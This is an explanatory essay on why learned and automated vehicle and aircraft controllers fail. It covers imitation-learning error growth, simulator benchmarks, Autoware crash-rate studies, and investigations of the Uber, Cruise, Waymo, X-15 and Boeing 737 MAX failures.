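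One medical experiment used simple models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one variant from such a group and predict about equally well. Using data from UK Biobank, a large health study, the researchers built 1,000 models that used different variants from these groups. All of them performed similarly on British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and a model's rank in one population was only weakly related to its rank in the other (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). A hospital that picked the best model on the British test would have gained almost nothing for its other patients. The maker of an insulin pump controlled by a learned model would face the same difficulty if it tested the pump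 on one group of patients and sold it to another.

Two releases of a robotaxi's software could likewise get the same test scores but behave differently in their first snow. A developer can check for this by training the same design several times and testing each copy in the same unusual situations. The *Fail2Drive* tests repeated the drives but not the training, so they can't show how much of a model's failure is due to its design and how much to one unlucky training run.

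### Errors that compound

A controller can also create its own distribution shift. Each steering error takes the car somewhere a good driver seldom goes, so the training examples seldom cover it. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University by imitating a human driver. The driver stayed in the lane, so the recordings hardly ever showed how to get back into it. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images to look as if the van had strayed, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back.

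Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can multiply. Suppose a controller makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in familiar situations, and a trip lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and every later step goes wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it then costs $T-t+1$ errors, counting itself. Adding up over all the steps gives

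$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, a car that always stayed in familiar situations would make 0.1 errors per trip on average. In the worst case, the average can reach about 50. About 90 in 100 of these worst-case trips contain no errors. In the other ten or so, the car makes its first error about halfway through, on average, and keeps making errors until the trip ends.

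If the mistakes all happen at the very start of the trip instead of being spread evenly, the total doubles to $\varepsilon T^2$, the bound that Ross and Bagnell proved. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this bound. In most driving, errors build up less, because a car that drifts a little can usually steer back. If a mistake adds at most $u$ errors before the car recovers, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the controller itself brings about, the total is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $u=5$, the same trip averages at most 0.5 errors instead of 50. Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy, but recordings of good driving contain few examples of it.

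Ross and his co-authors tested a simple steering controller in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. The controller learned from a human player's laps. Extra laps did not reduce its falls, since nearly all of them showed the same careful driving. The researchers then let the controller drive, asked the player how it should have steered in each situation it reached, added the answers to the training data and trained it again. After 15 rounds of this method, called DAgger, the kart never fell off.

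In a Super Mario game, a controller trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the controller had no examples of what to do when right up against one. When trained with DAgger, it learned to get free.

DAgger is awkward to use on public roads because it requires letting a half-trained controller make mistakes there. Waymo generates better alternatives to poor driving in its fleet's records, which serves a similar purpose, but its cars are already competent when they make those records. Developers who need thousands of early mistakes use a simulator.

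### Simulators that differ from the road

A model can also learn regularities of the simulator it trains in. In standard CARLA scenarios, parked cars face the usual way. When Gerstenecker and his co-authors turned some of them to unusual angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often still predicted the usual angle. In another CARLA scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary car, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, as if they had learned that only emergency vehicles fail to give way, although drivers of all sorts of vehicles do so on real roads.

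*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies of rare and dangerous driving situations, describes the gap between simulation and reality as a recurring limitation in this field. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over to real roads, but it argues that a model must be robust in CARLA before it can be robust outside it. This is plausible for a model trained in CARLA, but less so for one trained on images from real cameras, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look artificial.

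### Autoware at Mcity

Autoware is an open-source Level 4 driving system that outsiders can test freely, unlike a robotaxi company's software. In its usual configuration, neural networks detect vehicles and people in lidar and camera data and read the traffic lights. Autoware has mostly relied on hand-written rules and optimisation to predict what other road users will do, plan the path and control the car, although newer versions also offer learned planners.

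Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, tested Autoware at the University of Michigan in simulated traffic that imitates human drivers. They bypassed its object-detection networks and gave the planner the true positions of everything around the car and the state of the traffic lights. Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common and then gives the resulting crashes less weight. For example, if it makes red-light running 1,000 times as common as on real roads, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. From about 6,000 runs, they estimated that Autoware would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

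Much the same team later reported a fuller assessment at Mcity, the university's test facility, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It put the rate at 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the team having raised its human figure from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. Both papers report 936 hours of computing, so they may use some of the same runs.

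Liu and his co-authors also gave Autoware a kind of driving test covering 14 competencies, with between 33 and 99 cases for each. They ran every case three times, and a single collision was enough to fail a competency. Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing and always obeyed the traffic light. It hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of trials, even though it had their exact positions. It collided in 71% of trials when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. When it had to turn left across traffic, it collided in less than 3% of trials, which was still enough to fail that competency. The cases concentrated on dangerous situations, so these percentages don't show how often Autoware would collide in ordinary driving.

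The causes of some faults were easy to find once the simulator had exposed them. The car sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid another vehicle, and Autoware's developers fixed this when the team reported it. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because the module that predicts other cars' movements did not account for traffic lights. An engineer can find a missing rule like this by reading the code or the manual, but cannot find PlanT 2.0's reliance on traffic cones that way.

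The team bypassed Autoware's learned perception, so the crash rates mainly reflect its planner's performance. They show that perfect perception isn't enough for safe driving, but they provide little evidence about learned control, how Autoware would handle misleading sensor data, or commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match Waymo.

The team then tested a real Lincoln running Autoware on Mcity's physical track. It drove among virtual vehicles, again with perfect information about them, and again had various virtual crashes. In a separate test, a Tesla using its supervised Full Self-Driving system and its own sensors faced a dummy car and a dummy child, and passed all ten trials. This is a small sample, since a system that failed one such trial in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

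### From causes to frequencies

The paired routes in *Fail2Drive* can establish a cause. If PlanT 2.0 succeeds with cones and fails without them on the same road in the same traffic, the missing cones explain the failure. How often a system fails in service also depends on how often it meets each condition:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{c}\Pr(c)\,\Pr(\text{failure}\mid c)$$

An experiment measures how often a system fails in a given condition, but not how often that condition occurs. SimLingo, for example, collided in 87% of trials in which a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. If one trip in 10,000 includes such a group, SimLingo would have a collision of this kind about every 11,500 trips. If one trip in a million does, it would have one about every 1.15 million trips. The experiment does not show which figure is closer to the truth, and neither figure includes collisions in conditions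 that nobody thought to test.

The Michigan team tried to supply the missing factor by matching its simulated traffic to crash records. Its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The rates are close, but they describe human drivers among other human drivers. People may behave differently around a driverless car that brakes hard and then hesitates, as Autoware did in one *TeraSim* run before the car behind hit it. Only accident investigations and fleet records from real roads can show how often that happens.

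## What investigations of driverless-car failures found

Two US agencies examine most serious driverless-car failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what happened and recommends changes, but can't order them. It doesn't assign blame in its reports, and federal law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require a recall.

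### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. A safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, mostly from the car's own records:

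| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | The system classifies her as a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this vehicle will travel along the next lane |
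| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
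| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly eight metres in 5.6 seconds, so her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. Instead, the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object.

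The software also predicted each object's path partly from a goal that depended on the object's class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it gave no goal to an unknown object or to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, based on her movement, if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. Uber's training for safety operators, by contrast, included people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

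Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed the braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the car slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

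That choice probably mattered a great deal. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres away from the woman and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Police found that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If full braking had taken effect 0.3 seconds later, the speed at impact would have been about

$$v=\sqrt{19.3^2-2\times 9\times(22-19.3\times 0.3)}\approx 9\ \text{m/s}$$

or 20 mph, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

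Uber's design assumed that the operator was watching. The operator, whom Arizona later prosecuted, had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

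Uber's managers had made that assumption less likely to hold. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

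Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations in the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation suggests that Uber had removed a useful backup, but it is weaker evidence that the backup would have saved her, because it assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

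The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The facts do not require putting the operator first, because the pedestrian might have lived if the operator had looked up, if the software had kept a record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, or if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on. The NTSB's order reflects the job Uber gave the operator, but the agency also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. Whoever the operator is, a design that needs one person to pay attention for hours has an unreliable part.

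The investigators asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars and to evaluate those reports. The NTSB rated NHTSA's responses to both recommendations unacceptable, according to Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. He reports this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, an article about a later set of failures.

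### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

A driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, injured a pedestrian with a manoeuvre meant to make the road safer. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath.

The car then started moving again and dragged her about six metres, at up to 7.7 mph. Its software had registered the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over so that it wouldn't block traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for the company, found that her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

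The rule to pull over was reasonable for a scraped door, but it depended on the software being able to tell where an impact had come from and on nobody being under the car. No one was in the driver's seat to notice that either assumption was false. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise also failed to disclose the dragging properly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive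 regulators. That last finding deserves some caution because the lawyers worked for Cruise, although their report is otherwise very critical of the company. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. State officials had needed Cruise's cooperation to learn what its car did after the first impact, because Cruise owned the car's cameras and logs. The NTSB likewise relied on data from Uber for its timeline of the Tempe crash.

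### Waymo and school buses: a fault that came with an update

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may walk out from in front of or behind it. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued along the other side.

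NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after learning from a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cited only this incident, but the agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to an old feature interacting with a new software release. The feature kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release, dated 20 August, reached much of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the path. The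 feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases.

This was as much a problem of validity, in the sense used earlier, as of perception. The car could detect the bus correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the software prioritized moving out of the way over waiting.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. A safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October, and the company installed it on the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin's school district was also collecting evidence, and its letter to Waymo listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025). School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reported that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it. Some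 of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout began only that day.

Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later. All 3,067 vehicles it covered had already been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall did not change how they drove. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that, in the company's view, the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

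Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Austin's count of 19 violations may be higher because some violations led to no citation, or because some had other causes, which this fix could not be expected to remove.

The company also argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because sensors can't see through a bus. In January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). A car that had already stopped would not have hit her, though the braking probably spared her a worse injury.

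### The question to the remote assistant

The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 happened nearly two months after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up children on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

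The recall had dealt with cars that moved to get out of a bus's way, but this car had stopped correctly and moved because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Asking for help can make a machine safer when the person knows the right answer, as the woman does in Russell's hotel-booking game. This car was already doing the right thing, so asking created a new way for it to go wrong. The rule for acting on the answer made sense only if the assistant was more reliable than the car's own evidence, which included a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. If the software had required the car to wait until the arms went in, the wrong answer would have done no harm.

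The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The cause might be a poor image, a badly worded question, pressure to answer quickly or carelessness. Each would need a different remedy. NHTSA had seen the potential weakness. In the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

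### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency called the number of incidents large, but the total is not public.

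Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while up to 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If there was one incident a week before the fix, and the fix prevented 70% of them, there would be 9 incidents before it and about 10 after it, so most would still come afterwards. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time. NHTSA's finding shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not that it had no effect.

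Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. A violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and schools were closed for more than two of the eight months. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a violation. The reply is still some evidence of improvement, particularly if Austin's cameras were running throughout. A count of violations per thousand stopped buses, before and after each software release, would be much better evidence.

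### Closed freeways and police hand signals

Besides breaking school-bus rules, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, which led the company to recall nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo had restricted their freeway driving after incidents in April and May.

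The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the risk to workers in construction zones, and banned the cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

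One of the two November recalls covers the closed-lane incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo was still working to fix at the end of November.

A stop arm, a closed ramp and a raised hand all suspend the ordinary rules of the road, and all are fairly rare. Koopman considers failures of this sort typical of systems that rely on end-to-end learning. That fits the simulator experiments, in which learned models did worst in situations that called for behaviour rare in their training. But it doesn't establish why Waymo's cars failed. The one cause the company has described in detail was a conflict between two requirements, and in the January incident the car had stopped before a person gave it the wrong answer.

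### Causes without rates

Investigators can establish a chain of causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. In Tempe, they had positions to the tenth of a second and could ask what would have happened if the software had remembered the woman's path. They can also identify where people could have interrupted the chain, including people who were not at the scene. Uber's managers removed the second operator, Cruise's engineers wrote the rule to pull over, and Waymo's staff approved the August release.

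Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. At the usual 95% confidence level, one death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 trips and one in two million. Even this wide range is biased, since people study that route only because someone died there. Cruise, the company with the best data, estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

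In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars meets a stopped school bus. Publicly, Waymo's safety chief has said only that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly," in a statement reprinted by Education Week (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that the cars break school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo says its cars do better than humans. Outsiders can't check either claim without a count of encounters and a comparable count for human drivers. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't settle the question, because a fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still be worse around school buses.

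### Why a fix is a new risk

In all three cases, the dangerous behaviour began as a solution to another problem. Uber suppressed braking to prevent false alarms, Cruise's cars pulled over to clear the road, and Waymo's moved to avoid blocking buses. Fixing these behaviours involves similar trade-offs. A car that waits longer for school buses may block an ambulance, and one that brakes sooner for possible pedestrians may be hit from behind.

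Engineers usually test a fix first on the incident that prompted it. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake immediately in an emergency. It then simulated the crash and reported that the new version would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the software had to get right. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. False alarms were the original reason for the suppression, and they might be more common at speeds like 39 mph, at which the crash happened.

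A software change can do harm far from its target. In Waymo's August release, new predictions altered the effect of an older feature. A developer can look for such interactions by running every release through a library of old situations, but the library has to include the right situation, and the test has to run long enough, since one that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have recorded a success.

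The problem is worse with learned components, because retraining a network to correct one prediction can alter weights throughout the network and change its behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it. Waymo described its school-bus fix as a change in priorities, which should be easier to check than a retrained network. But it installed "other enhancements" related to school buses at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

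Experience with an earlier software release is also weaker evidence about how the next one will behave. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Koopman argues that if the school-bus fault was new, different software had driven those miles, so they did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo said in its recall report that the behaviour was new.

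The most reliable remedy in these cases was to narrow the operating domain. Keeping a car off freeways requires only a map and a rule, and anyone can check whether it works. Austin's school district asked for a similar limit: Waymo would keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that they would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it would comply. Waymo refused because, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. The wrong answer from Michigan came five weeks later, during the hours when the district had asked Waymo to stay away from its schools.

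## What investigations of aircraft and medical-device failures found

Investigators have rarely examined learned software in a crashed aircraft or a failed implant, because few contain any. The nearest precedent in aviation is the X-15, an American rocket plane. One of the three built had a controller that adjusted itself in flight, and that aircraft broke up over California in November 1967, killing its pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

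### How the X-15 adjusted itself

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 rocket plane at 45,000 feet. The X-15 then climbed to the edge of space, where the air is too thin for its tail surfaces to have much effect, and minutes later descended through air thick enough to tear it apart.

The pilot's stick told the controller how fast the aircraft should rotate, and the controller moved the tail surfaces to correct any error. In simplified form, for the up-and-down motion of the nose,

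$$\delta = K\,(q_m - q)$$

where $q_m$ is the wanted rate of rotation, $q$ is the measured rate and $\delta$ is how far the tail surfaces move. The number $K$, called the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. If it is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft starts to shake. The highest safe gain is large in thin air and small in thick air.

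The controller, called the MH-96, found this limit by trial as it flew. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the method. The controller filtered its own output to pick out the frequency at which instability would first appear, then compared the size of that signal with a threshold:

$$y = |\text{filtered output}| - k_{\text{set}}$$

It lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative, so in principle the gain always stayed just below the level that would cause instability.

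Engineers wrote this rule rather than training the controller on examples. But the controller's behaviour depended on what it had measured since take-off, so it resembles what the FAA calls "learning" AI more closely than a frozen model does.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rated it better than the conventional system for flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft manageable even after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could fly it unaided. But because the system helped to compensate for failed electronic components, pilots generally did not notice the failures. It also removed the changes in stick force that normally alert a pilot that the aircraft is slowing down.

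The method worked only if the filtered signal reliably showed that the gain was too high. Electrical noise could imitate that signal and drive the gain down just when the pilot needed it. The opposite error was more dangerous: a large command could push the electronics to their limits and mask the signal, and the controller then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, fell behind and swung back and forth. They controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch used up all their movement, the pilot had no roll control. NASA reported that this had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

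### The last flight

One minute after release on 15 November 1967, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. The electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes, degraded the controller and set off warning lights. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, rocked the wings for another experiment, but they rocked further than planned, and the nose began to drift right.

At the flight's peak of 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a mode pilots used only occasionally. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, found signs that he later responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Ground controllers, who had no display of the aircraft's heading, told Adams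 he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at about 45 degrees. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The air is about twelve times as dense at 65,000 feet as at 118,000 feet, so the controller's gain needed to fall steeply during the dive, but the oscillation kept it high. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, less than five minutes after its release.

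The Air Force and NASA accident board attributed the X-15's drift to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and its break-up to the adaptive controller. The board recommended a heading display for the control room and vertigo tests for pilots. Neither measure concerned the controller, but the only X-15 that carried it had been destroyed.

Barshi and colleagues later examined the same evidence and put more weight on events before the spin. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment that arced, because they did not consider the experiment critical to flight. The ground team had seen erratic data and heard Adams report malfunctions, but it did not abort the mission. This part of their argument rests on recorded times and radio calls, whereas vertigo was speculation even in the original report. But the decision to abort must have looked harder during the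 flight than it does on a timeline.

Both investigations concluded that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues added that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the controller off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But he was dealing with several malfunctions at once, and a safeguard that relied on him to remember a switch at that moment was weak for the same reason as Uber's, which relied on a safety operator to watch the road for hours.

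Dydek and colleagues argued that the X-15 would have completed every flight safely with a modern adaptive controller whose stability is mathematically guaranteed. They simulated the accident by assuming that one tail surface had lost 80% of its effect. The simulated aircraft drifted and dived much as the real one had, but its wings didn't rock excessively and it never recovered from the spin. The result shows that the newer design can handle that particular fault, but not that it would have coped with arcing equipment or a pilot who misread his instrument.

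### The Boeing 737 MAX: a fatal rule with no learning in it

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was a fixed rule that engineers wrote, not a learned system. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

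NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how MCAS worked. MCAS pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

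The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators had found a badly calibrated replacement sensor. In about the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right soon after take-off. All 157 people aboard died.

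Boeing had assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation on the assumption that pilots would deal with it promptly. The flight data show how that assumption failed:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement | Several other warnings appeared at the same time, and neither crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
| Correcting it takes no exceptional skill or strength | After the Ethiopian crew apparently cut off the electric motor, the stabiliser stayed in a nose-down position and they had to keep pulling on the control column |
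| Pilots immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, and MCAS kept starting again |
| Pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | The Ethiopian crew seem to have used the cut-off switches and later turned the motor back on; MCAS acted once more and the aircraft dived |

Boeing was following FAA guidance. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* put the expected response time at three seconds and reported that the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column vibrate to warn of a stall and produced conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered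 how these warnings would affect the pilots.

Another crew had flown the same Lion Air jet with the same sensor fault the day before it crashed. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut off the stabiliser motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off for good. The flight landed safely, but this was the only one of the three crews in these accounts to recover. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed the crash partly on the fact that pilots had never been told how to respond quickly. After the crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include an instruction to cut off the motor and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data suggest they used them, but they still did not recover, so instructions alone were not enough.

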